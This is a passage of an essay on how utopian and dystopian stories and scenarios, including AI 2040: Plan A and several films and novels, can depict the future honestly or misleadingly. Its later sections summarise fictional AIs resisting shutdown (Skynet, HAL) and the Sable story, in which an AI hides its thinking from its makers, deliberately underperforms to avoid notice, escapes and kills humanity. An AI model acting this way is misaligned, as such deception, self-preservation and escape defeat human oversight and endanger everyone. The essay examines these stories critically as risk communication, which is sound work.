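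Karnofsky puts two worlds in between. In the more conservative one, nobody has to work for food or medicine, and people spend their time on art, games and science far more ambitious than today's. In one artwork, the audience lives through 50 years of an invented person's life, including a marriage that slowly falls apart, and then wanders into a bar where a band is playing a song that perfectly fits the moment. Critics review the whole experience as a song. People still compete, get jealous, make fun of one another's tastes and fail at what they most wanted to do. The more radical world is similar, except that meditation and similar practices have made almost everyone much calmer, so failure hurts less. He admits that it already sounds a little duller and stranger.

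A range lets readers compare neighbouring worlds and see what is lost at each step. Someone who likes the world of art and games but balks at universal calm learns that they want failure to hurt a bit, which they might never have discovered from a single utopia. But Karnofsky's range mostly runs from familiar to strange, and other differences matter as much. Both middle worlds keep property and inequality, for example. Karnofsky recognises that some people want to abolish inequality and others to preserve it, but his range offers egalitarians little to choose from.

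### Letting people choose for themselves

Karnofsky's last world contains the other four. Everyone starts in a waiting room with a door to each, and people live long enough to spend a couple of ordinary lifetimes behind every door. Some choose to remember that they can come back, while others choose to forget and find themselves in the waiting room again after ten years. Anyone can design a new world and add a door. Karnofsky finds this fairly satisfying, although he wouldn't say that of any of the four worlds alone.

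The philosopher Robert Nozick had defended a similar idea in the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He listed several dozen people, including Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor, Hugh Hefner and the reader's parents, and asked whether one kind of life could be best for all of them. He concluded that utopia would be a framework in which people freely join and leave many different communities, and no community can impose its ideals on the rest.

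Nozick reached the framework through a thought experiment in which you can create any world you like, with any people you like, but each of them can create a world of their own and move there. If you make yourself emperor, your subjects will leave for somewhere that treats them better. A world will last only if nobody in it can imagine another lasting world that they would prefer. This is a strict check on wish-fulfilment, because authors can have only what the other inhabitants would accept.

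Nozick knew that real communities can harm their neighbours, that moving is expensive, and that nobody can create ideal companions at will. A community may also hide the alternatives from its members, especially children. Nozick said that children must somehow learn about them, but he didn't explain how. Similarly, in Karnofsky's waiting room, people who remember the doors cannot convince those who chose to forget, so a person could spend ten miserable years without knowing there was a way out. Nozick also thought that the framework was equivalent to a minimal state, which protects people's rights but does not redistribute wealth. A critic can answer that the freedom to leave is of little use to people who can't afford to move, or whom no other community will accept.

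### Novels that show the price or keep the conflict

A framework also gives readers little idea of what life inside it would be like. Novelists can show that, and some of the best have avoided the usual faults of utopias by including something a propagandist would leave out.

Ursula K. Le Guin's story *The Ones Who Walk Away from Omelas* (1973) opens with a summer festival in a happy city. The narrator invites readers to add whatever they like to the city, then asks whether they believe in it yet. Guessing that they don't, the narrator describes a child whom the citizens keep locked in a filthy basement room. The citizens all know that their happiness depends on the child's misery. Most come to accept this, and a few leave the city for good. The story is partly about happiness that depends on suffering and partly about readers who cannot believe in happiness until they see someone suffer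 for it. Those readers are mistaken, because some improvements, such as the end of smallpox, have no victims. But an author who cannot say what a good future would require should at least check whether it depends on someone's suffering.

Le Guin's novel *The Dispossessed* (1974), subtitled *An Ambiguous Utopia* in many editions, portrays anarchists who live on a barren moon without private property or government. Le Guin plainly sympathises with them, yet drought brings them close to famine, a jealous superior holds back the physicist Shevek's work, and fear of what the neighbours think restrains people much as laws do elsewhere. Some of these troubles are bad luck, but the pressure to conform comes from the society's own principles. An author who shows costs of that kind has thought about how the society would really work.

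Iain M. Banks set most of the conflict in his Culture novels outside the utopia itself. The Culture is a galactic civilisation run by vastly intelligent machines called Minds, where nobody is poor and people do more or less as they please. The plots tend to follow agents who interfere in less fortunate societies, often by underhand means. The main character of *Consider Phlebas* (1987), the first of the novels, fights against the Culture because he distrusts a society run by machines, so readers meet a serious objection to it before they learn to like it. The drawback is that readers see less of contented daily life, which Orwell thought nobody could describe.

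A story needs challenges. A dystopia is full of them, a fake utopia has a secret to expose, an imperfect utopia has problems left to solve, and Banks could always bring in an enemy from outside. Stuart Armstrong, who had warned about siren worlds, described writing a story about a utopia without any of these devices. He also wanted his world to include believable people, including internet trolls and fanatics, and to be good for them too.

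The machines in Armstrong's setting could grant any wish, so feeding people was easy, but he still had to decide what to forbid. A man might want to purge himself of sinful thoughts or make ten trillion copies of himself. Someone might want to join a group whose members don't want them. If nobody may be nasty, the people who enjoy being nasty lose out. Armstrong looked for something worth keeping in every way of life. Even a repressive theocracy might give people a sense of place, and he wanted to offer that without the repression. He conceded that he had crammed in so many ideas that he sometimes told readers things he should have shown them. One reader replied that writing a utopia was easy and that sitcoms do it every week, because nobody in them is ever in danger of dying and the stakes are a little embarrassment or a small loss of status.

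### A contest with rules

In 2022 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies, ran a contest to see what futures people would imagine under fixed constraints. Entrants had to describe a world in 2045 where AGI had existed for at least five years and the United States, the European Union and China were in a steady, if uneasy, balance. The world could not be a dystopia or have gone through any major wars or global catastrophes. Each entry needed a timeline of events from 2022 to 2045, two short stories about a day in somebody's life, answers to set questions and a piece of original art or other media.

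Mako Yass's *Peace Through Prophecy*, in which people get better at forecasting and cooperating, won first prize. Another finalist, *Hall of Mirrors*, is much less cheerful than the rules might suggest, because in it AI has broken people's shared sense of what is real.

The rules curbed some kinds of wish-fulfilment. Entrants could not jump to a pleasant 2045, because they had to provide a timeline showing how the world got there and explain how people had kept AGI safe and avoided war. But the organisers made the biggest optimistic assumption by requiring that everything had gone reasonably well. Anyone who worked through the timeline and decided that no such world was plausible could not enter. Judging the entries also brought back the problem of choosing whichever future looks best. No one ran the same contest without the constraints, so we cannot tell how much difference they made.

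### A good ending that its authors want governments to carry out

*AI 2040: Plan A* goes further than any of these, because it is meant as advice. The AI Futures Project published it on 9 July 2026 under the names of Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, Brendan Halstead, Eli Lifland, Ryan Greenblatt and Daniel Kokotajlo. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, contributed some of the text but stayed off the list of authors, partly so that he could discuss the plan freely without causing the others trouble. In the team's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, a race to build superintelligence ended in either extinction or rule by a tiny group. *Plan A* is their account of what should happen instead:

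- **2029.** The United States and China agree not to race. They take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, track down existing ones, and move them to licensed data centres that both sides' auditors can inspect. The authors estimate that the auditors would find 98.5% of the chips.
- **Early 2030s.** AI companies publish their research, so dozens of others around the world catch up. The two governments set a limit on how capable AI may be and raise it together.
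- **Mid-2030s.** They stop at AIs about as able as the best human experts and run huge numbers of them in heavily guarded data centres. One of the main jobs of these AIs is to work out how to build AI that is not misaligned.
- **2040.** Once they are sure that they have succeeded, governments give AIs the final say over matters such as launching nuclear weapons. Humans keep control of ordinary policy, and superintelligence follows.

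If the deal breaks down, the data centres built since it began are to be destroyed, so that nobody can restart the race with far more computing power than before. The economy grows very quickly. Only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036 or 2037, and everyone receives a dividend that rises from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for falling prices.

The scenario's writers call it a recommendation because they do not expect governments to follow it. They wrote it as a story because they think most AI policies prove unworkable when someone tries to describe, step by step, how they would succeed. They call this test *scenario scrutiny* and complain that people rarely apply it to policies they like. The test appears to have shaped the plan. The 2040 date, for instance, is a compromise. Rushing would leave too little time to solve misalignment, but waiting longer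 is risky because treaties decay, better chips make cheating easier, and a country that had hidden 1.5% of its chips might build something dangerous after a little more than a decade.

Kokotajlo expects a much darker future than the one in *Plan A*, so readers who mistook the story for a forecast would think him more optimistic than he is. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), summarizing his interview on the *80,000 Hours Podcast*, report that he and his co-authors put the chance of something like *Plan A* happening at 5–20%, and that he sees roughly a 15% risk of total catastrophe even if it does. Multiplying these gives a chance of about 4–17% that governments adopt the plan and avoid total catastrophe. Asked for his overall view, he said that people will probably not solve these problems in time.

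The good ending also rests on large assumptions. Alexander says openly that America makes only good choices in the story because it was written that way, while every other country behaves realistically and cheats when that is to its advantage. This is reasonable in advice to the American government, since advice has to consider what would happen if someone followed it. But the assumption covers more than one wise president. The deal has to survive at least two presidential elections, and voters have to approve vast new payments to themselves and a good deal else. In the story, this is possible because AI forecasters and advisers become so trustworthy that politics improves. The story also depends on China agreeing, on guards being able to contain AIs as clever as the best humans, and on those AIs helping to solve the problem that makes them dangerous.

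Alexander remarks that the safest speed turns out to be one that ends poverty and disease within a decade, which should please people who want AI to go faster. He says the rest of the team was not aiming for this, and jokingly credits divine benevolence. Readers who distrust attractive futures will want to check the reasoning behind this result in particular.

### What critics and authors have said since

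Journalists seem to have accepted the label. Axios' *First look* (2026) presented the plan as a prescription, and Semafor's *View* described it as advocacy. But the Semafor column also said that the plan "reads a bit like a fairy tale" in which leaders set aside politics and greed, and suggested that an optimistic message might persuade more people than fear had. Kokotajlo answered that the aim was careful analysis, not persuasion, and that he hoped "more savvy people" would turn it into something inspiring. His reply is slightly odd, since the AI Futures Project calls the plan its "positive vision".

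Pethokoukis (2026), in *Superintelligence soon*, found the economics weak and proposed that readers may dismiss a whole scenario if one key premise is plainly absurd. That rule is too harsh, because a false premise undermines only the conclusions that depend on it, and some ideas in *Plan A*, such as inspecting data centres, don't depend on its growth figures. Its defenders can be too generous in the same way. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, the blogger thezvi cites the *Plan A* team's strong forecasting record, including Greenblatt's second place among 413 entries in 2025. That record is a reason to take their predictions seriously, but forecasting skill doesn't make someone good at judging what governments should do.

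The most useful criticisms concern what the plan leaves out. One reader, commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement, asked why the American government never takes over the AI companies, since they are unpopular and a politician could win votes by promising to do it. Other critics have objected that if companies publish all their research, someone may find a way to build dangerous AI on modest hardware without inspectors noticing. The plan largely discounts this possibility. One reader who agreed with the plan on this point estimated that about 90% of progress in AI algorithms depends on large amounts of computing power. If that estimate is wrong, the inspections matter much less.

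Kokotajlo and Larsen have been fairly open about the plan's weak points. According to Lawfare, Kokotajlo soon changed his estimate of how likely governments are to adopt it. The day after publication, Larsen (2026), in *Plan A*, a post that lists further work, admitted to "tons of uncertainty" and asked other people to write detailed scenarios for rival plans. Events are unlikely ever to test the effects predicted in *Plan A*, because its authors think the world it describes will probably never exist. For now, readers can only compare one story with another, so having several detailed scenarios would help.

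### A wonderful world that misses most of what matters

Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argue in *No Easy Eutopia* that even if everything goes well and people become rich, free and happy, the world could still be a great disappointment. They imagine a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people at a time live wonderfully happy lives, free to do almost anything that harms nobody. War has ended, nature has recovered, and animals hardly suffer. They argue that even this world might have less than half the value of the best future humanity could realistically achieve.

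They define "half the value" using gambles. The best future is more than twice as good as another if a 50–50 gamble between the best future and extinction would be better than getting the other for certain. They accept the unpleasant consequence that, if they are right, we should prefer a 60–40 gamble between a near-best future and extinction to a guarantee of any one of many worlds that seem marvellous to us.

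Their main reason is that the value of a future may be more like a product of many factors than a sum. Suppose a future is scored from 0 to 1 on each of ten factors. A future that scores 0.9 on every factor is worth 0.9¹⁰, or about 35% of the maximum. A future that scores 1 on nine factors and 0.1 on the tenth is worth only 10%, although its average score is 0.91.

People could get any of several factors badly wrong. They might treat conscious digital minds as property, or they might give them votes and then lose control to a population that grows much faster than their own. They might fill the world with blissful beings who never learn or achieve anything, which would be very good if pleasure is all that matters but a terrible waste otherwise. People living in such a world might not notice the mistake. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that most people in history lived among grave wrongs,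 such as slavery, that often did not seem wrong at the time.

Moorhouse and MacAskill say that the common-sense utopia would be wonderful in absolute terms. It falls short only against an extremely demanding standard, partly because they think a galaxy full of flourishing lives could be billions of times better than a single solar system of them. People who doubt that value grows with size in this way can refuse the 60–40 gamble, although Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that it is surprisingly hard to work out a moral view on which a near-best future is easy to reach.

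The argument applies more strongly to authors who claim to describe the *best* future than to those who describe a better one. Avoiding one mistake on the list can mean making another, so any detailed picture will look like a catastrophe to somebody. For example, the same population can be too small on one view and too large on another. An honest author can say which of these questions the picture settles and leave the rest open. Karnofsky would go further and leave most of these questions to trial and error. He expects people who improve the world in small steps, and can refuse the steps they dislike, to end up somewhere far better than any utopia he can imagine today.

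Trial and error works only while people can still change course. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that the first rush to claim other star systems could permanently settle who owns nearly everything, and that it could begin within years or decades if AI makes industry grow explosively. *Plan A* gives people longer to think, but its AIs would have to be good at philosophy to help with questions like these. One co-author has since said that this may be very difficult and that the team should have thought about it more carefully. The team did work out how to divide up the galaxies but, according to Astral Codex Ten, moved that part from the main story to an epilogue and a supplement because they worried that talk of galaxy auctions would put off policymakers in Washington. A policymaker who reads only the main story will therefore miss what may be the most permanent decision in the plan.

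## The case for depicting bad outcomes, and how to do it honestly

The mistakes people most need to imagine in advance are the ones they can't undo. They can learn about ordinary dangers from accidents, as engineers learned to build better bridges after some fell down. But *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) points out that trial and error is useless against a disaster that wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects.

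Experience can mislead. People who have lived through several small floods tend to treat the worst of them as the worst there could be, and build their houses accordingly. Nobody has lived through human extinction, so it is easy to feel that it couldn't happen. A story can supply some of the missing experience. A voter who reads an official estimate of 30 million deaths doesn't learn what the survivors would eat or who would bury the dead, but a film can show her both.

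### Two television wars and some very small drones

The case for warnings is strongest where experts understand the danger well and viewers can do something about it. Nuclear war in the 1980s met both conditions.

Around 100 million Americans watched *The Day After* on ABC on 20 November 1983. The first part shows ordinary life in and around Kansas City and Lawrence, Kansas. Then missiles launch from silos among the farms, and incoming missiles hit the area. The survivors face radiation sickness and a shortage of doctors, and neither they nor the viewers learn who fired first. The director, Nicholas Meyer, didn't want a disaster movie with heroes, and he later compared the result to a giant public service announcement. In the closing text, the makers warned viewers that a real attack would probably be worse.

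The BBC's *Threads* followed in September 1984. Barry Hines wrote it and Mick Jackson directed it. The film is set in Sheffield and combines drama with documentary-style captions and narration. The city's emergency committee has a plan, but its members die in their bunker. The story continues for 13 years, through a nuclear winter and failed harvests, to a generation of children who can barely speak. Jackson thought that people, especially politicians, could not picture nuclear war, and he wanted to give them images that would help them think about it.

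Both directors could draw on doctors' records of what happened at Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Scientists still argue about how severe a nuclear winter would be, but nobody doubted that the weapons existed or what one does to a city. Someone making a film about an AI takeover has no such records.

*Slaughterbots* (2017) falls somewhere in between. The Future of Life Institute, which later ran the contest for hopeful futures, made the film of just under eight minutes with the computer scientist Stuart Russell to win support for a ban on weapons that choose their own human targets. Campaigners showed it at a United Nations meeting in Geneva. In the film, an executive on a stage shows off tiny drones that recognise a face and kill its owner. News reports then describe unknown attackers using them on politicians and students. At the end Russell appears as himself, says the film shows what would happen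 if people combined technologies that already exist, and urges viewers to prevent it.

The switch from actors to Russell shows viewers where the fiction stops. But he vouched only that the technology existed. The defence analyst Paul Scharre objected in *IEEE Spectrum* that the film also assumed that governments would mass-produce such drones, fail to keep them from terrorists and have no good defence against them. Russell and several colleagues disputed this in the same magazine. Whoever was right, viewers could easily have thought that Russell's assurance covered the politics too.

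### What a story does to a disaster

Bostrom asked his readers when they had last seen a film in which humankind suddenly goes extinct, with no warning and no other civilisation to replace it. Such a film "wouldn't be much fun to watch", so hardly anyone makes one. He suggested that people judge which futures are realistic partly by which ones feel familiar from films and novels. If so, they overrate dangers that make good stories and dismiss the rest as far-fetched. He called this *good-story bias* and thought that people who suspect they have it should give more credence to boring possibilities and less to dramatic ones. The argument is plausible, but he offered it as a supposition and didn't measure the bias.

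Yudkowsky made a similar remark in passing in *Eutopia is Scary*, writing that the futures in which things go wrong are "probably just blank". A novelist can do little with a blank future, because a story needs characters.

Storytellers usually leave survivors. Even *Threads*, a very bleak television film, follows a young woman who lives for ten years after the bombs. Nevil Shute kills everyone in his novel *On the Beach* (1957), but the fallout drifts slowly, so his Australian characters have months to say goodbye. People who know only such stories may come to expect that any disaster will leave some people alive and with time to respond.

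Storytellers also like villains, because a villain gives the audience someone to blame and the plot a motive. But relying on villains suggests that disasters need bad intentions, and that we would be safe if we kept the wrong people or machines out of power. A story also needs a fight that either side could win, so the stronger side has to be careless or slow. H. G. Wells complained in *The Extinction of Man* (1897) that any London reviewer would call human extinction an impossible theme for a story. In his own novel *The War of the Worlds*, infection kills the Martians and humanity survives.

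Stories about a close fight suggest that courage matters most once the trouble has started. But if a disaster takes only an afternoon, everything useful has to happen beforehand, in committee meetings and laboratories that few people would want to watch. Such distortions can make the future look better as well as worse than it is. Someone who learned about AI from films might greatly overrate the chance that it will hate us and underrate how completely we could lose.

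### Is it like *The Terminator*?

In *The Terminator* (1984), a defence computer called Skynet tries to exterminate humanity and sends an android assassin back in time. Journalists often refer to the film when they write about AI, which irritates many people who work on the risks. In 2021 a host of the podcast *The Weeds* asked the journalist Kelsey Piper whether the danger in the film's sequel was real. She answered that AI risk doesn't look much like it, and that stories in which robots develop "a deep loathing for humanity" had damaged serious work. Yudkowsky had complained in a 2018 interview about journalists who put a picture of the Terminator on every article.

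The blogger skluug collected these remarks and argued that the honest answer to the host was yes, apart from the time travel. People worry about AI for the same two reasons that make the films work. We may build AI more powerful than ourselves, and it may not share our goals.

In the first *Terminator* film, Skynet attacks people because it sees them all as a threat, not because it hates them. In the second, it fights back when its operators panic and try to shut it down. This is close to what AI researchers call *instrumental convergence*, the idea that some steps help with almost any goal. A machine whose goal is to win at chess, for example, has a reason to stop people from switching it off, since it can't win while it is off.

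People who avoid comparing AI risk to *Terminator* can also misdescribe the worry. In a *Vox* article headlined "AI disaster won't look like the Terminator. It'll be creepier," the journalist Dylan Matthews described a scenario by the researcher Paul Christiano in which AI systems seek influence, which Matthews took to mean persuading people. Christiano later explained that he had meant control over resources in general, including the military, and said that this part of his account really was more like *Terminator*.

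A stronger criticism than the one about hatred is that the films mostly show people fighting robots and winning. Anyone who takes the whole plot as a guide will think that the danger lies in armed machines and that not building them would be enough. According to AISafety.info, a site that explains AI risk to newcomers, a superintelligence would be unlikely to use killers in human form. Comparing AI risk to the films can also make professionals suspect that the speaker got the whole idea from the cinema. Skluug called it "fundamentally dishonest" to deny the resemblance for fear of looking silly, but later withdrew this as too idealistic, because busy people may decide within seconds whether an idea deserves a hearing.

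Most of this disagreement is about what "like" means. The films' premise resembles the worry but their plot does not, and saying so takes only a few seconds. Someone who answers "No, nothing like that" and then describes a machine that kills everyone to stop them switching it off will leave listeners confused or suspicious. "Worse than *Terminator*" is more accurate in one respect, since the people who worry most don't expect a fair fight.

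### Ways to tell it straight

Writers have found several ways round the distortions. Each has a cost, and most good warnings combine more than one.

The oldest method is to tell a story of harm without malice. King Midas asks that everything he touches turn to gold, and it does, including his food. In the sorcerer's apprentice story, an enchanted broom fetches water as ordered and floods the house. HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), turns on the astronauts when they discuss disconnecting it, because it thinks that would endanger the mission. The trouble comes from what people asked for and how much they depended on the result, so the audience can't conclude that kinder machines would solve it. AISafety.info recommends treating such tales as illustrations, not arguments, and notes a dispute about how well they fit current AI. Chatbots usually understand what people mean,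 unlike the magic that ruined Midas, but a system can understand what we want without caring about it.

Another way is to have *reasonable people take each step* towards the disaster. In *Fail Safe*, a 1962 novel by Eugene Burdick and Harvey Wheeler that Sidney Lumet filmed in 1964, a technical fault sends American bombers towards Moscow. Their crews ignore the order to return because their training has warned them that an enemy could fake one. That rule is sensible, as are most of the others that lead to catastrophe. The American president, who is neither stupid nor cruel, ends up ordering the destruction of New York to convince the Soviet Union that the attack was a mistake. Viewers can't conclude that a better president would have prevented the disaster. But a series of sensible decisions can also make the ending look inevitable, so it helps to show where somebody could have stopped it.

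A third way is to *present the best argument for the bad world*. Yudkowsky complained in *Building Weirdtopia* that utopias and dystopias both "confirm the moral sensibilities you started with". Readers of a typical dystopia hate what they expected to hate and learn nothing. Aldous Huxley made that reaction harder in *Brave New World* (1932). His World State breeds people in bottles, sorts them into castes and keeps them content with casual sex, dull entertainment and a drug called soma. Near the end, one of its ten rulers, the Controller Mustapha Mond, defends it to John, an outsider who grew up reading Shakespeare.

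Mond has read Shakespeare too, and agrees that *Othello* is better than anything his own society produces. He once did forbidden research in physics and had to choose between exile and power. He argues that great art and free science need instability, and that people who have suffered war prefer comfort. He cites an experiment in which the rulers filled Cyprus with members of the cleverest caste and left them to govern themselves. Nobody wanted the menial jobs. Civil war killed most of the settlers within six years, and the rest begged the Controllers to take over again. John answers that he claims the right to be unhappy. Mond points out that this includes the right to cancer, hunger and constant fear, and John accepts the whole list.

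The exchange is honest because readers have to work out what they would give up. It also helps to separate real objections from mere strangeness. Karnofsky examines *Brave New World* as a supposed utopia that Huxley presents as a dystopia, and considers it in terms of the dullness, sameness and unfamiliarity that he thinks put readers off nearly all utopias. Readers could get used to scented baths and silly films, but stunting lower-caste embryos so that they will enjoy dull work is much harder to excuse as a matter of taste.

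Huxley still skewed the debate between Mond and John. Mond cites an experiment on Cyprus that Huxley invented and gave a convenient result, and John can choose only between the World State and a life of poverty and superstition on a reservation. In a 1946 foreword, Huxley called this limited choice the most serious defect in the story and said he would now offer John a third option, a community of exiles who use science for human purposes.

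### A disaster made of bad apartments

A fourth way is to depict a mediocre failure instead of a spectacular one. In spring 2025 the blogger titotal published *Slopworld 2035*, a story in which AI less capable than people ruins the world because people believe the hype. A corporation replaces its architects with a chatbot. A developer called Thom uses it to design an apartment block, which ends up with no boiler room and permanent black mould. Underpaid workers in India secretly take over whenever the bot gets stuck. Thom still makes a profit because the design was so cheap, and his tenants put up with the mould because of the housing crisis.

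In titotal's story, other industries copy a corporation's trick until too few experts remain to fix the mistakes. The corporation's executives are mostly sincere, so the story needs no villain. It also doesn't assume that AI must be brilliant to be dangerous, and it shows harm that most readers could recognise from a bad customer service line. But even this story ends dramatically, with an AI warning system mistaking escaped balloons for missiles and starting a nuclear war.

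The section after the story is at least as useful as the story itself. In it, Titotal writes that the story is not a forecast and probably won't happen, then gives sources for each of its ingredients. For example, lawyers have filed court documents containing cases that a chatbot invented, and remote workers in India reviewed about 70% of the transactions in Amazon's supposedly automatic shops. Readers can check these claims and see which are out of date. Titotal cited the poor results of language models on olympiad mathematics, but within a few months OpenAI and Google DeepMind had models that scored at gold-medal level. This weakens one ingredient, but it is still just as plausible that managers will trust a product too much.

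Titotal's essay also illustrates the fifth way, which is to *state the likelihood outside the story*. A story can't express uncertainty well, because only one of the possible outcomes happens in it. Readers also suspend disbelief, which is the wrong frame of mind for judging a forecast. So titotal explains separately that the scenario is unlikely, because it requires better AI than existed in 2025, a public much fonder of AI than the real one, and oligarchs strong enough to ignore voters. Titotal still thinks it more likely than the usual stories of machines taking over, because it could happen with weaker AI, whether or not that AI is misaligned.

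Authors sometimes add a statement about how likely the events are for reasons other than informing the audience. The film of *Fail Safe* ends with a note that, according to the Defense Department and the Air Force, their safeguards make such events impossible. The note gives viewers no way to judge that claim. "Very unlikely" is better but still vague, since some people would use it for a 10% chance and others for one in a million. Any such statement can also be lost when people share clips and summaries, which is a problem for any frightening scenario, including the extinction ending of *AI 2027*.

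### Sable

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, combines argument with fiction on a larger scale. Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of superintelligence, and Soares is its president. The first part of the book argues that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, the second tells a story about an AI called Sable, and the third discusses what to do. In the story, Sable learns to hide its thinking from Galvanic, the company that made it, and avoids proving a famous mathematical conjecture because that would attract attention. Eventually it escapes, gathers power and wipes out humanity.

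The online *Resources for Part II* says that the story "isn't a prediction". Each step may be plausible, but the whole path is unlikely. Ten steps that are each 80% likely, given the ones before, have only about an 11% chance of all happening. *Resources for Part II* argues that the destination is much easier to predict than the route, because many routes lead to it. Twenty separate routes with a 2% chance each would add up to 40%. The arithmetic is sound, but it doesn't establish how many such routes there are, or what share of the other routes end well.

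*Why did you pick this setup?* is unusually frank about how its writers shaped their story. They started it soon because the near future is easier to write about, and they left out the strange details that a real future would contain, which makes the story "more plausible, and thus less realistic". They could have let Sable become superintelligent almost at once, but they slowed the expansion because a faster story would have felt less believable. They made Galvanic fairly careful to give Sable a challenge, but not careful enough, partly because they thought that was realistic. The ending, by contrast, is their best guess about what a superintelligence could do within the limits of physics, which is a claim about what is possible, not about what will happen.

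Yudkowsky and Soares add that ten or a hundred stories might have been more convincing. That is doubtful if the same people write all of them, since authors who expect ruin will think of ways it could happen. Their better suggestion is that unconvinced readers write a detailed story in which things go well. They say that such stories tend to make the AI too easy to control or too weak. A reader who tries this will at least find out which assumption they and Yudkowsky and Soares disagree about. Yudkowsky and Soares say that their case rests on the arguments in Part I, not on the details of the story.

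The plot still drew criticism. Scott Alexander's *Book Review* calls the second part a "specific sci-fi story" with "appropriate caveats", but objects that the new technique behind Sable's abilities feels like a deus ex machina. Asterisk's *More Was Possible* finds that roughly the first two thirds of the book repeat a case that its authors and their circle made online between 2005 and 2008. Clara Collier, who wrote that review, objected in a discussion of *Contra Collier on IABIED* that Sable "quite literally wakes up overnight" with both the ability and the desire to escape and take over. She thinks the authors believe that their case doesn't depend on such a jump, but the story contains one.

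Others wanted more evidence. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* criticizes the book for relying on parables and analogies, including a whole part about Sable, where readers would expect evidence. In *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a sympathetic reader says he had hoped for a detailed account of how modern AI works and why current safety methods are likely to fail. Lawfare's review praised the prose but judged the central claim "unproven" because the book had not settled how hard it is to align AI, whether misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, or what will happen before the first superhuman system exists.

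These are fair criticisms of the book as a whole, but they don't show that the story was dishonest, because a labelled illustration isn't supposed to prove anything. Part II may still frighten readers who found Part I inconclusive into agreeing, and no label can fully prevent that. An author can make it less likely by showing which parts of the plot matter to the argument.

A film of the story does this rather well. AI in Context, the video channel of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, made the 40-minute retelling. 80,000 Hours' *If anyone builds it, does everyone die?* presents the film with its references, including a list of its differences from the book and the reason for each. In the book, Sable thinks in long strings of numbers instead of words, and a newly discovered technique lets it work as a single mind across hundreds of thousands of chips. In the film, it reasons in words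 and runs as many separate copies, like a more capable version of today's models. Some changes only saved time, but others show that the story doesn't depend on those inventions. The changes don't settle Collier's objection, since an ordinary model could also improve suddenly or gradually.

### Whether fear discredits the cause

Even an honest warning may do harm if people come to see those who give it as cranks. The newsletter Changing Lanes ran another *Book Review* of Yudkowsky and Soares under the line "The cause of AI safety deserves better than this". Its main complaint was that they never establish that a capable AI must come to want things. When it reposted the review, the newsletter added that a recent Anthropic experiment suggests this may be starting to happen. A weak case presented with great confidence could make officials less willing to listen to a stronger one.

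False alarms have harmed people as well as damaging credibility. Alexander's example is the fear of overpopulation, which led to the forced sterilisation of millions of people. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018) the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that constant talk of catastrophe can also make people give up, since there is little point in working for a future they don't expect to see.

Staying silent about a risk can also do harm. Alexander recalls the early weeks of 2020, when journalists called a pandemic speculative even though the virus had already escaped any realistic containment. *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"* adds that people's feelings have no bearing on whether a risk is real, but matter a great deal if it is, because frightened people may either act or despair. Advocates should therefore settle whether a warning is true before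 deciding how to word it. They mostly guess about the wording. Alexander notes that MIRI thinks the public is tired of cautious language, its more moderate rivals think blunt language alienates people in government and industry, and each side "coincidentally" believes its own style is also better publicity.

Fear does not always discredit a cause. Skluug quotes the philosopher Toby Ord on *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, two films about objects from space threatening the Earth. They came out a few years after astronomers watched a comet hit Jupiter, and Ord thinks they helped win lasting support for the search for dangerous asteroids. But astronomers had seen a real impact, and governments could respond by buying telescopes. Ord was not optimistic about repeating this success with other risks. It probably helps if a frightening story also proposes a response, as *Slaughterbots* did, and it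 certainly helps if viewers who check the facts don't find that the author exaggerated them.

### How much detail is too much

A warning can also be too informative. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) writes that sceptics say the risks of superintelligence sound like bad science fiction, and reasonably ask for detailed, plausible scenarios. But most people who could write a convincing route to extinction hesitate to share it because somebody might follow it, and Nielsen thinks they are wise to hesitate.

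He calls this a "persuasion paradox" and lists two more. Any route that people can describe in detail today doesn't need superhuman intelligence to discover, so describing it can't show what superintelligence would add and may still be dangerous. And a sufficiently strong argument that disaster is coming will probably lead people to prevent it. A sceptic can dismiss a vague story as hand-waving and a precise one as something that governments could guard against.

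Nielsen contrasts this with the physicists Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein, who warned President Roosevelt about nuclear weapons with specific claims about which materials would sustain a chain reaction. They could be specific partly because they wrote to him privately. Authors who know something dangerous can likewise show the details privately to a few experts or officials who have a reason to see them and the power to act. The public then has to trust those readers, which is a drawback because experts chosen by the author may share the author's mistakes.

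Storytellers can usually warn the public about a disaster without teaching anyone how to cause it, because a warning needs consequences much more than methods. In *Threads*, Hines and Jackson showed what a bomb would do to Sheffield without explaining how to build one, which voters didn't need to know. Viewers can use an account of who made which decision, what each person knew at the time and where somebody could have stopped. An author can say openly that she has left a step vague for safety. The omission will put off some sceptical readers, but it doesn't mislead anyone about what the disaster would be like, and she can still publish her evidence that the danger exists.

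## The case for using a detailed story as a forecast

Yudkowsky and Soares told readers not to take the story of Sable as a prediction. Other writers put dates on the steps of a story, offer it as their best guess about the real future, and accept that people will check it. Defenders of this practice have to answer an argument that Yudkowsky made in 2007. He had noticed that more than half the time, when he tried to introduce the subject of advanced AI, somebody brought up *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots.

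### Why invented events are poor evidence

Yudkowsky complained that people who bring up *The Matrix* know it is fiction but reason as though it had happened somewhere else. When he mentions a very smart AI, they ask whether that didn't lead to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, as if it were a historical event. He once made the same mistake himself. In an argument about connecting brains to computers, somebody cited an advanced traveller in a Vernor Vinge novel who didn't seem very powerful. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised that he was discussing a fictional character as if he were real. The novel shows only that Vinge chose to write the character that way, perhaps because he expected such technology to be weak, or perhaps because it suited his plot.

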